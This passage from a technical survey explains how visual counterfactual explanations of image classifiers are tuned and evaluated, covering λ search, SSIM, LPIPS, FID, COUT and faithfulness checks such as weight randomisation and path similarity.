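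Kolek and colleagues avoid inpainting when they fill the removed parts of an image. If a mask deletes a dog's ear and the inpainting model draws a new one, the class probability stays high and the ear appears irrelevant. ACE avoids this problem because its inpainting restores the seed's own pixels outside the mask. Filling the removed parts with noise has the opposite drawback, because it gives the classifier images unlike any it was trained on.

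### When the heatmap is wrong

A mask from a faulty heatmap can hide the evidence that the optimised image should reveal. Suppose a heatmap for the two-pixel example marks only the first pixel, although the second has the larger weight. Changing the first pixel by 4.17 still raises the score by 12.5, which flips the decision. Because the rest of the image matches the seed exactly, a viewer concludes that the first pixel drives the decision.

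Fong and colleagues cite experiments in which some heatmap methods, though not all, gave the same map whichever output they were explaining, or even whatever the network's weights were. A mask made from such a map reflects the picture instead of the model. Coarse maps are another problem. For one of the two deepfake detectors, the heatmap has only 7 by 7 cells, so each covers about 2% of the face. Ntrougkas and colleagues also note that detectors increasingly rely on fine traces with no particular location, which no mask of this kind can isolate.

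A heatmap can correctly show which parts of the image led to the current decision and still exclude a place where new evidence would have to appear. ACE changed a driving classifier's decision between "forward" and "slow down" by adding traffic-light colours to buildings, and turned some zebras into sorrel horses partly by adding a stable-like background. A mask confined to the road or the animal would have prevented these changes. The watermark that Boreiko and colleagues found for "granny smith" also appeared in pictures that had contained no text.

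Luu and colleagues checked their results by running Score-CAM on the finished images, and it highlighted the edited features. This is weak evidence, because Score-CAM had also determined where edits were allowed. Repeating the optimisation without the mask would be a more independent check. If the decision then flips because of a change in a region the mask had excluded, that region needs testing on the model before anyone dismisses it as background.

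## Setting the strength of the closeness term

After choosing the distance, the image prior and any mask, one still has to choose λ, the weight of the closeness term. According to *Feature Accentuation*, a very large λ gives a result that a person can't tell from the seed image, and a very small λ gives one that looks the same as a result without the closeness term. Changing λ visibly changes the picture only between these extremes, in what the paper calls the sensitive region.

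### Searching for λ

A user can find this region without inspecting pictures, because the distance between the result and the seed in the penalised layer follows the same pattern. When the paper pushed the iguana photograph towards "terrapin", a kind of turtle, both the distance and the picture stopped changing at very large and very small λ. This suggests the following search:

1. Fix the penalised layer, the image parameterisation, the learning rate and the number of steps. The layer and the parameterisation both affect which λ works.
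2. Optimise once with a tiny λ, such as 10⁻⁶, and once with a huge one, such as 10⁶, and record the two distances.
3. Choose a distance between them and try a λ midway on a logarithmic scale, here λ = 1.
4. If the result is too far from the seed, raise λ. If it is too close, lower it. Halve the remaining interval each time.

The paper specifies only the two extreme runs and a search between them. One simple way to search is to repeatedly halve the interval on a log scale. The starting interval spans twelve orders of magnitude, so six trials narrow λ to within a factor of about 1.5.

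Halving requires that a larger λ never gives a larger distance, which is true of exact solutions. Let λ₂ be larger than λ₁, and let the best images for the two values have scores s₁ and s₂ and distances d₁ and d₂. Each image is the best for its own λ, so

s₁ − λ₁d₁ ≥ s₂ − λ₁d₂ and s₂ − λ₂d₂ ≥ s₁ − λ₂d₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the scores and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 0, so d₂ cannot exceed d₁ when λ₂ > λ₁. Real optimisers stop at local optima, where this can fail, so starting with a coarse sweep of λ is safer.

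The search finds a λ for a given distance but does not determine which distance is best. A person still has to judge that by comparing a few pictures from the sensitive region, although moderate values of λ tended to give activations more like those of real photographs of the class.

To find out how often a user must repeat the search, *Feature Accentuation* tested 50 random photographs on InceptionV1 and VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-19. It raised each photograph's second-highest logit at many values of λ, then rescaled each photograph's distances to run from 0 to 1. The sensitive region differed greatly between the two networks but much less between photographs, so one search per model and layer may be enough for many images.

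However, the rescaling hides differences in absolute distance. The same λ can put two photographs halfway along their own ranges while changing one far more than the other. The test also used logits that were already high, but a counterfactual may need shapes that the seed lacks.

By contrast, Boreiko and colleagues found that the best distance weight differed between examples when they used a classifier to guide a diffusion model, with one weight on the class score and another on the ℓ1.5 distance. A distance weight of 0.2 worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah, but the same settings produced nothing meaningful for turning a fig into a pineapple, which worked best at 0.025. None of the settings they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. A single λ is therefore worth testing on several images and target classes before relying on it.

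### Why the useful range can be narrow

With an unsquared distance penalty, the two-pixel example had no useful range at all: the image stayed at the seed for λ above 5 and moved away without limit below it. The same happens with any linear score. Let the weights be w and the change be δ, so that the score rises by w · δ and the penalty is λ‖δ‖. Among all changes of length t, the one along the weights raises the score most, by ‖w‖t. The best possible net gain is therefore

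(‖w‖ − λ) · t.

This gain changes sign at λ = ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for the weights (3, 4). When λ is below this threshold, the change keeps growing until it reaches the limits on pixel values or the run ends.

Other distances also have a threshold, equal to the largest gain in score possible from a change of one unit in that distance. For the same weights, the threshold is 4 under ℓ1 and 4.5 under ℓ1.5.

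The score of a real network usually levels off, which widens the range. Suppose the score rises at first by 5 per unit of distance, and this slope halves every 10 units. The image then settles where the slope equals λ, which is at 10 units for λ = 2.5, at 20 for λ = 1.25 and at 30 for λ = 0.625. If λ is above 5, the image still does not move.

The threshold may also explain why a λ chosen for one network does not suit another. If two networks compute identical scores, but one has activations ten times larger in the penalised layer and weights a tenth as large in the next layer, its distances in the penalised layer are also ten times larger, so its threshold is a tenth as high. Differences of this kind could account for much of the gap between InceptionV1 and VGG11, although the paper does not test this.

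Changing a network's weights can have the same effect. When *Feature Accentuation* randomised the weights in more and more of a network's layers but kept λ at 0.1, the penalty came to dominate and the pictures stopped changing. An unchanged picture may therefore mean only that λ is too large for that network. Ntrougkas and colleagues avoid this problem in Counter-DECEIVR, the method for explaining deepfake detectors, by setting the length of each move along the detector's gradient relative to the generator's own step, whatever the gradient's original size.

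### Budgets, learning rates and early stopping

A budget sets the largest distance directly, so it needs no search for λ, but someone still has to choose ε. Boreiko and colleagues found that their budgets worked for most images, though some images needed only a small budget and others needed a large change of colour or shape. They consider it best to let the user vary the budget interactively and watch the changes develop. In their paper, they show the results for several budgets side by side.

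The classifier's final confidence helps identify a budget that is too small. After correction for the classifier's general over- or underconfidence, successful counterfactuals typically reached a confidence of 97% or more. The soccer ball that could not become a tennis ball stayed below 80% even at the largest budget.

Budgets do not carry over between models either. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) finds that models with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of change before their decisions flip. The same budget may therefore be more than enough for one classifier and too small for another.

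The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also affects closeness. *Feature Accentuation* warns that a rate suited to starting from noise can be too large for starting from a photograph. In its tests, the image jumped far from the seed in the first steps and never returned, while a smaller rate kept it recognisable. At the start, the distance from the seed is zero, so the penalty has little effect and the first step follows the score alone.

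The optimiser can also stop as soon as the decision changes. In the two-pixel example, suppose the decision flips when the score has risen by 12.5. Without any penalty, small gradient steps from the seed then end at (1.5, 2), the smallest change that flips the decision. When the score is not linear, the path can bend and end further from the seed than necessary. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) checks the classifier after every step and stops at the flip, whereas ACE typically runs for a fixed number of steps.

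Stopping as soon as the predicted class flips leaves the image on the edge of the new class, where a tiny change could reverse the decision. FiRe leaves a margin by using a threshold of 0.85 for the target class. Early stopping also needs a decision to monitor. Accentuating a unit inside a network involves no such decision, so it requires a penalty, a budget or a fixed number of steps.

### When guidance begins

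Methods that edit through a generator can also control the size of the edit by setting when the classifier's gradient begins to influence the image. Ntrougkas and colleagues call this starting point τ, measured in the 28 steps that Counter-DECEIVR takes from noise back to an image. Before step τ the method only steers back towards the seed, so a smaller τ permits a larger edit.

They swept τ over its whole range for one face. At τ = 28, the method takes no guided steps and only reconstructs the photograph. The flip rate at this setting was 0%, so encoding and decoding the face does not by itself change the detector's decision. As τ fell, the edits became more drastic. At the lowest values, the generator redrew most of the masked region and the person's glasses vanished. The mask kept the background intact even at τ = 0.

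Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute the missing glasses to the generator rather than to anything the detector responds to. A lower τ weakens the closeness term, but it also gives the generator more steps in which to move the image towards the kind of face it tends to produce. The prompt "A real face" also guides these steps. Repeating the run at the same τ without the detector's gradient would show which changes the generator makes on its own.

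Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that ACE has too little freedom to change the image. It starts from only slightly noisy images, which in their view restricts it to nearly adversarial edits that flip the decision without revealing what changed. They conclude that the right size of change depends on the case, and they let the user set τ.

### Whether the smallest change is best

Many methods treat the smallest change that flips the decision as the ideal. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, link this preference to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements in terms of the closest possible world in which things differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists minimality as a metric, giving the usual reason that small changes make a counterfactual understandable and believable.

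There is a good argument for keeping changes small. Any photograph of a cheetah would be a valid counterfactual for a photograph of a cougar, but the two would also differ in background, pose and lighting, so a viewer could not tell which difference mattered. Bender and colleagues accept that a large distance fails to separate relevant from irrelevant features.

They nevertheless reject the smallest change as the goal. Suppose a classifier is almost undecided about whether a face is smiling or serious. A faint mixture of unrelated pixels may change its decision, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier to understand.

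Suppose, for example, that the score is linear, with a weight of 3 on the mouth and 0.5 on each of 100 faint features, and that it must rise by 3.

| Change | Mouth | Each faint feature | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest under ℓ2 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| Mouth only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest ℓ2 change is about half as long, but most of its effect comes from features that nobody would notice. The smallest ℓ1 change alters only the mouth. The dispute is therefore partly about which distance to minimise. Bender and colleagues want to change only a few features that are meaningful to people, whereas minimising ℓ1 distance over pixels produced the coloured dots on the dung beetle.

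They also object that a search for the smallest change may find an adversarial one. An image prior keeps the search among natural-looking images, but a classifier's score can have small, accidental dips there too. The search may stop in one, although the score behaves quite differently over larger changes. Their own method therefore follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier, and their tests support it on most of the datasets they tried.

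Experiments with people give mixed evidence. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, so that the network would label them correctly. The students changed the digits significantly more than three of the four automatic methods did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes, and they changed the digits less than the other students did, but still more than those three methods. In a pilot with five people and simple drawings, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled a mushroom, while the automatic methods altered a few pixels imperceptibly.

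These results show what people draw to correct a program, which may not be what helps them understand it. People also can't see the gradient, so they could hardly have found the smallest change even if they had wanted to.

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested how well people learned from counterfactual explanations. Participants in an online game fed aliens with leaves from five plants and tried to make the herd grow. After every second round, they saw choices that would have worked better. One group saw the choices closest to their own, and the other saw only choices that occurred in the model's training data. Of the 74 people in the analysis, those who saw the closest choices had larger herds in the last two of twelve rounds. The groups found the explanations equally useful, but only the group that saw choices from the training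 data identified the relevant plants more often than chance.

Every change in that game was a number of leaves, which anyone could read. The smallest change to a photograph is often invisible, so the result supports small changes in images only after another regulariser has ruled out the unreadable ones. Even when the features are readable, people care about more than distance. The pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between common metrics and the explanations that users preferred.

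*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that a strong closeness term can also hide a misleading cue that the seed does not contain, if adding the cue takes a larger change than strengthening something already in the picture. A strong term can also expose such a cue. When Boreiko and colleagues changed a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but for "white shark" they got only a grid like the bars of a diving cage. They suggest that the cage was easier for the optimiser to produce than the shark. A much larger allowed change might have added a shark as well and made the cage less conspicuous. Running the same seed at several strengths shows which features appear first and which need a larger change.

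## Measuring closeness and the change in output

Researchers usually describe a finished image with separate measures of how close it is to the seed image, how natural it looks, and how much it changed the model's output. An image can do very well on one of these and badly on the rest.

### Distance, SSIM and LPIPS

The ℓp distances that limit an optimisation can also measure how close its result is to the input. They are easy to compute, but they depend on resolution. Doubling an image's width and height while keeping the same visible change multiplies the ℓ1 distance by 4, the ℓ1.5 distance by about 2.5 and the ℓ2 distance by 2. They also ignore how the changed pixels are arranged, which is why faint stripes counted as closer to a uniform grey than a second uniform grey did.

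SSIM, the structural similarity index, corrects part of this. It slides a small window over both images and compares average brightness, contrast and pattern at each position:

SSIM = (2μμ₀ + c₁)/(μ² + μ₀² + c₁) · (2κ + c₂)/(σ² + σ₀² + c₂)

Here μ and μ₀ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ² and σ₀² are their variances, and κ is their covariance, which is high when the pixel values in both windows rise and fall together. The constants are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1.

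SSIM is 0.999 for the uniform greys of 0.50 and 0.52 and 0.90 for the stripes and the grey of 0.50, so it ranks the pairs as a person would. If the same stripes lie on a patch that already varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 0.995. Fine patterns therefore lower SSIM only slightly in textured areas, where people also find them hard to see.

Because SSIM averages over windows, a small edit can decide the outcome while barely lowering the score. If an edit destroys all similarity in 2% of the windows, SSIM falls by only about 0.02. Ntrougkas and colleagues compared their deepfake method, Counter-DECEIVR, with DISC, an older method that fits a separate network to every photograph. On one detector and dataset, both had an SSIM of 0.963 and flipped almost every decision. But their COUT scores, which are higher when the largest changes move the decision early, were 0.815 for Counter-DECEIVR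 and 0.189 for DISC.

LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce at several layers of a trained network. It weights the squared differences to match people's judgements of similarity and adds them up, so 0 means no difference. In the same comparison, DISC had the lower LPIPS, at 0.018 against 0.036. Ntrougkas and colleagues object that SSIM and LPIPS hardly change after a small decisive edit but change a lot after a large irrelevant one.

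LPIPS also makes the explanation of one network depend on a second. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ℓ2 in its method instead, because an opaque distance would undermine its aim of a fully transparent procedure. It still reports LPIPS so that readers can compare the results with earlier work.

### Counting changed attributes

For faces, researchers can count changes in named attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. A separate network labels these attributes in the seed and the result, and the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of labels that differ. CelebA, the usual dataset of celebrity photographs, has 40 attributes.

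A low count is not always good, because some attributes tend to occur together. A real smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a realistic edit changes several labels. A second measure, correlation difference, compares the changes with the correlations between attributes in the photographs, and lower is again better. The two measures can disagree completely. For smiles in larger face photographs, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports the following scores for ACE and DiME.

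| Method | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, ℓ1 distance | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| ACE, ℓ2 distance | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| DiME | 2.63 | 1.82 |

A very low count of changed attributes can be a warning that the labelling network missed the edit. Luu and colleagues report an average of 0.84 changed attributes when they altered the apparent age of a face. An average below 1 means that the labelling network found no changed attribute in at least 16% of the faces. If the count included age, the network did not detect the change in those faces that was supposed to explain the classifier's decision. The edit may have been too subtle for the network to detect, or adversarial.

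Yes-or-no labels also hide differences of degree. A face-verification network classified 98.3% of DiME's smaller face images and 99.9% of ACE's as still showing the same person, but the underlying similarity scores differed more, at 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for ACE.

### FID and the unchanged image

FID measures realism for a whole set of images. It runs two sets through a network, usually an image classifier called Inception, and summarises each set's features by their means and covariances. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

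FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The m's are the mean features, the C's are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real photographs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 and the optimised images have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Because FID depends only on means and covariances, a few ruined images in a large set may barely change it.

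What an FID measures also depends on the comparison set, which differs from paper to paper. Ntrougkas and colleagues compare their results with the seed images, so their FID measures closeness to those images. Zaher and colleagues, who search for counterfactuals along paths through an image generator, compare their results with training photographs of the target class.

Images that the optimiser never changed get perfect closeness scores, with an ℓp distance and LPIPS of 0, an SSIM of 1 and no changed attributes. Their FID is also 0 when they are compared with the seeds, and very low when they are compared with other photographs of the same kind. The flip rate would reveal this failure, but it would not reveal an adversarial change that flips the decision without visibly changing the picture. For this reason, Ntrougkas and colleagues treat the best values of FID, SSIM and LPIPS as lying between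 those of an unedited image and those of a ruined one.

Split FID prevents pixels copied from the seed from improving the score. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* introduced the procedure, which divides the photographs into two groups, alters one group, compares it with the other, and averages ten such rounds. For smiles in the larger face photographs, ACE with the ℓ1 distance had an FID of 3.2 against 18.1 for DiME, but the split scores were much closer, at 20.2 and 27.7. For age, ACE with the ℓ2 distance had a lower FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a higher split FID (28.2 against 27.8). That last difference is too small to mean much, especially as Luu and colleagues point out that split FID varies with how the groups are drawn.

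However, splitting does not solve the problem of the unchanged image. Unchanged photographs from one group are still real, so they would score about as well against the other group as any method's images could.

When Boreiko and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ1.5 and ℓ2, they avoided rewarding very small changes by including the FID for out-of-distribution images in their average. They took these images from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O and optimised each one towards the class that a group of classifiers predicted for it. The unchanged images are far from ordinary ImageNet photographs and get a poor FID, so only a substantial change can improve the score.

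| Starting images | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Unusual photographs | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |

ℓ1 was only 2.7 points behind ℓ1.5 on ordinary photographs, but 13.1 points behind on the unusual ones. The larger gap is consistent with the coloured dots and incomplete changes in the ℓ1 images.

Another option is to report two FIDs. *CounterFlow* (2026), which trains a model to convert images from one class to another, measures the distance to the source images and to the target class separately. If the target is "dog", unchanged photographs of cats score well on the first and badly on the second, while unrelated photographs of dogs do the opposite. Comparing the two scores also helps to locate a fault. When the researchers trained the model on random pairs of images instead of similar ones, both scores worsened, and on the small photographs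 of CIFAR-10 the distance to the source worsened more.

### Flip rate and confidence

The flip rate, or share of successful attempts, is the most direct measure of whether a method works. However, adversarial changes also count as successes, so a method can have a flip rate of 100% even if people can't read its explanations.

Which images flip also affects the other measures. Bender and colleagues, for example, compute the rest of their scores only on images that flipped. Suppose one method flips 50 easy images at a distance of 5 and 50 hard ones at a distance of 15, for an average of 10. A second method flips only the easy images, at a distance of 6. The second method has the lower average distance, although it changed the easy images more and failed to flip the hard ones. Comparing the methods only on images that both flipped would avoid this.

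*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* counts an image as a success only if the decision flips and the distance from the seed stays below a threshold. This excludes unchanged images and those that need a drastic edit to flip the decision. However, the choice of threshold can change the ranking of methods, and a small adversarial change that flips the decision still passes.

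Target confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the chosen class, distinguishes a flip at 51%, which leaves the image at the edge of the class, from a flip at 99%. The flip rate counts both equally. Confidence is hard to compare between models because many networks are systematically overconfident or underconfident. Boreiko and colleagues correct for this by dividing all the logits by a constant, chosen on separate photographs so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the probability of the first class is 98%. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the decision. The correction does not help against adversarial changes, which can also reach very high confidence.

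### COUT

COUT is short for counterfactual transition. Ntrougkas and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by how much they differ between the seed and the counterfactual.
2. Copy them from the counterfactual into the seed in T steps, largest differences first.
3. Record the model's scores for the target class and the original class at the start and after each step.
4. For each class, add up the scores, counting the first and last at half weight, and divide by T.
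5. Subtract the original class's result from the target class's result.

The score lies between −1 and 1. The following example uses four steps and a two-class model, so the probability of the original class is always 1 minus that of the other class.

| Target score | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

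For image A, the target class scores (0.05 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.45)/4 = 0.70 and the original class scores 0.30, so COUT is +0.40. For image B, the target class scores (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.45)/4 = 0.30 and the original class scores 0.70, so COUT is −0.40. Both images flip the decision and end with a confidence of 0.9 in the target class. Their COUT scores differ because the largest changes were enough to flip the decision in image A, while image B also needed the smaller ones.

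An image can therefore flip the decision and still have a negative COUT. When ACE exchanged zebras and sorrel horses using the ℓ2 distance, it flipped 81% of decisions with an average COUT of −0.25. The failures don't fully explain the negative average, because even if each had scored −1, the successful images would still have averaged about −0.08.

Ranking pixels by how much they change can mislead. If a generator recolours someone's hair while making a faint but decisive change to the mouth, the hair pixels are inserted first and COUT falls. An adversarial attack that alters a single pixel would score very highly, because the first step produces its whole effect. COUT rewards concentrated changes whether or not they are meaningful. The model may also never have seen such partly edited pictures in training, so its scores for them may be unreliable.

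COUT values are rarely comparable between papers. For smiles in the larger face photographs, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports a COUT of +0.65 for DiME, whereas *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports −0.28. The settings probably differed, since DiME flipped 97% of decisions in the first paper and 90% in the second. DiME had flipped only 41% before the first paper's researchers adjusted it for these images. Qiao and colleagues interpret a negative COUT as a lack of confidence in the flip, but image B is a counterexample.

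The number of steps also limits the maximum score. With ten steps, a face that a two-class detector initially classifies as fake can score at most 0.95, because the starting image has a twentieth of the weight and contributes nothing positive. Ntrougkas and colleagues state that they used ten steps but report 0.990 for one such detector, so that figure must come from a different setting or formula.

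Zaher and colleagues use the name COUT for a different quantity, computed from activations instead of pixels. They divide the rise in the target logit, Δf, by the distance that the activations h moved in the classifier's last layer before the logits:

COUT = Δf/(‖Δh‖ + a tiny constant).

They argue that pixel curves can look good even when the optimiser has exploited adversarial directions, and that their version takes less computation. This version has no fixed range, so its scores of 0.09 to 0.43 cannot be compared with those above.

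Their version also fails to measure how concentrated the change is. A logit is normally a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so Δf = w · Δh. Apart from the tiny constant, the ratio is ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between the change and the weights. With weights (3, 4), a change of any size along (3, 4) scores 5, while any increase in the first activation alone scores 3. An invisible change that moves the activations in the direction of the weights would get the highest possible score.

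### How far the measures agree

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) compares five earlier methods with its own, Mirror-CFE, on several measures. Mirror-CFE moves an image's features across the classifier's decision boundary and trains a network to turn the result into a picture. The paper tests two versions, one that stops just past the boundary and one that continues to the mirror image of the starting point. Among the earlier methods, PGD is a plain adversarial attack, REVISE and CEM run a separate optimisation for each image, and ExpGAN and C3LT use trained generators. These are the results for handwritten digits.

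| Method | ℓ1 | LPIPS | FID | Flip rate | Flip rate after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.96 | 2% | 15% |
| CEM | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.71 | 3% | 16% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.25 | 100% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.20 | 100% | 99% |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 8.95 | 100% | 79% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 0.31 | 15.62 | 100% | 74% |
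| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26.22 | 100% | 61% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that ℓ1, LPIPS and FID rank the methods similarly, and that methods with a high flip rate tend to have larger distances. The table supports the second conclusion for LPIPS and FID, since the two methods that almost never flipped a digit have the lowest scores on both.

The three distances agree less consistently across datasets. A rank correlation is 1 when two distances put the methods in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations between pairs of distances, calculated from the published scores, range from 0.71 to 0.89 for pictures of clothing, from 0.32 to 0.60 for digits, and from 0.08 to 0.75 for blood cells. These figures are rough because there are only seven entries.

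A method can flip most decisions and still stay close to the input. On the clothing pictures, Mirror-CFE just past the boundary had the best ℓ1 (0.12), LPIPS (0.10) and FID (2.80) and flipped 99% of decisions. Much of the apparent conflict between flipping and closeness comes from REVISE and CEM, which hardly worked in these tests, though REVISE flipped 98% of decisions when Zaher and colleagues ran it on animal photographs.

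The last column is a check for adversarial changes. Blurring should erase fine patterns, so a large drop in the flip rate suggests that the flip depended on them. The check is unreliable because blurring evidently changes some decisions by itself, as it raised the flip rates of REVISE and CEM. It also misses some adversarial changes. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their own blood-cell example just past the boundary as adversarial, yet that version's flip rate on blood cells stayed at 99% after blurring. Bender and colleagues use a separate non-adversarial rate for the same purpose.

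### Robust versions of LPIPS and FID

An optimiser can exploit LPIPS and FID, as it can other distances based on ordinary networks. R-LPIPS and R-FID use the same formulas but take the features from a robust network. Zaher and colleagues report both versions of each measure for their animal photographs.

| Distance used in the search | FID | R-FID | LPIPS | R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, as a penalty (REVISE) | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
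| None | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Last layer of the explained classifier | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Robust ResNet-50, with a path | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The pixel penalty gave more realistic images than no distance term when measured by ordinary FID, but less realistic ones when measured by R-FID. REVISE had the highest flip rate of all the methods and the worst R-FID, so neither the flip rate nor ordinary FID would have revealed the problem. FID and R-FID use different features, so a rise from 18.5 to 50.1 means little by itself, and the useful comparison is between methods within a column. That comparison may favour the last method, which used a robust network in its search.

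Robust versions of LPIPS, such as R-LPIPS, are less easily distorted by adversarial changes to an image, but they do not show whether such a change fooled the classifier. Like a robust distance penalty, R-LPIPS stays low when an invisible change flips the classifier's decision.

| Measure | What it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp distance | How much did the pixel values change? | Arrangement and meaning of the changes |
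| SSIM | Are local brightness, contrast and pattern preserved? | Small edits that decide the outcome |
| LPIPS | How different do the images look to a trained network? | Distortions that the network ignores |
| Attributes changed | How many named traits differ? | Traits without a label, and traits that belong together |
| FID | Does the set resemble a reference set? | Faults in single images, and missing changes |
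| Split FID | The same, without credit for copied pixels | Missing changes |
| R-LPIPS, R-FID | The same as LPIPS and FID, with features that are harder to fool | Invisible changes that fool the classifier |
| Flip rate | How often did the decision change? | Whether the change means anything |
| Target confidence | How sure is the model of the new class? | Whether the change means anything |
| COUT, pixel version | Do the largest changes move the decision? | Small decisive changes, and whether any change is meaningful |

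## Checking that the image reflects the model

An optimised image can stay close to its seed, look natural and flip the model's decision, yet mislead a viewer about the model. The flip may come from a pattern that works on only one network, and the visible change may come from a generator. Faithfulness tests differ in how much a good result proves. Some show only that the explanation depends on the model's weights, while others check whether it exposes a cue that researchers planted in the training data.

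### Randomising the weights

A network's behaviour comes from its weights, so an explanation should change when random numbers replace them. *Feature Accentuation* applied this test, which other researchers had proposed for heatmaps, to a photograph of a junco, a small bird. It accentuated the four classes with the highest logits, all birds. With the intact network, the junco changed towards the chosen species. As random weights replaced the trained ones in more layers, the images moved towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing.

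The shift to random targets is the hoped-for result. The images that the optimisation left unchanged are harder to interpret, because λ stayed at 0.1 throughout and the closeness term came to dominate. The explanation has changed, as the test requires, but perhaps only because λ is too large for the randomised network. A fairer test would search for λ again after each round of randomisation.

Passing the test proves little even then, because adversarial noise also depends on the weights and would pass too. The test is more useful for exposing methods that rely on a generator. Väth and colleagues got meaningful-looking changes for an untrained network, and the meaning can only have come from the diffusion model.

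### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can depict something the unit never responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that combines three signals: F, the activation of a unit that responds to feathers; D, the activation of a unit that responds to donuts; and E, the output of a small classifier that returns 1 for photographs and 0 for images optimised from noise. With a very large constant k, the new unit A computes

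A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut term drops out and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so A equals D and the optimiser draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualisation without any loss of accuracy. They added filters that stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that optimised images reach.

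Both tricks would probably work less well against accentuation. The optimiser starts from a photograph, where E is 1, and a strong closeness term may keep activations within their natural range. Someone who expected accentuation could still train the classifier to detect accentuated images.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose a person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and that these activations are 1 and 0. If they guess 0.5 for every other image, they will never be off by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The proof concerns predictions for all possible images, so an explanation of one photograph may still be correct for that photograph.

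### Path similarity

Few people expect sabotage, but an ordinary network might also process optimised images differently from photographs. Path similarity tests for this by comparing two images' activations layer by layer. For activations a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … with averages ā and b̄, the Pearson correlation in one layer is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

It is 1 when the activations rise and fall together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

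Geirhos and colleagues used a rank-based version and rescaled it so that the similarity between photographs of the same class is 1 and the similarity between photographs of different classes is 0. If these similarities are 0.5 and 0.3 in some layer before rescaling, a visualisation whose similarity to photographs of its class is 0.32 scores 0.1.

In about the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that the network processed an optimised "cat" about as differently from real cats as it did photographs of flowers or pizza. The score rose in the last third, unsurprisingly, since the optimiser raises the logit that these layers feed. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. They call the check necessary but not sufficient, since a visualisation that passes may still be misleading.

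*Feature Accentuation* ran a similar check on 1,751 photographs that the network had classified correctly, drawn from 50 ImageNet classes. It accentuated each photograph towards its own class at λ values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with 100 optimisation steps and a penalty on layer mixed3a. It then compared each result with the other photographs of the class, excluding the seed photograph because its similarity to the result would be trivially high.

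With no penalty, the accentuated images drifted towards the unnatural paths of feature visualisations. With the strongest penalties, they matched the class very well in early layers but less well in later ones. With moderate penalties, they matched photographs of their class better on average than those photographs matched one another, and the paper calls these images "super-natural".

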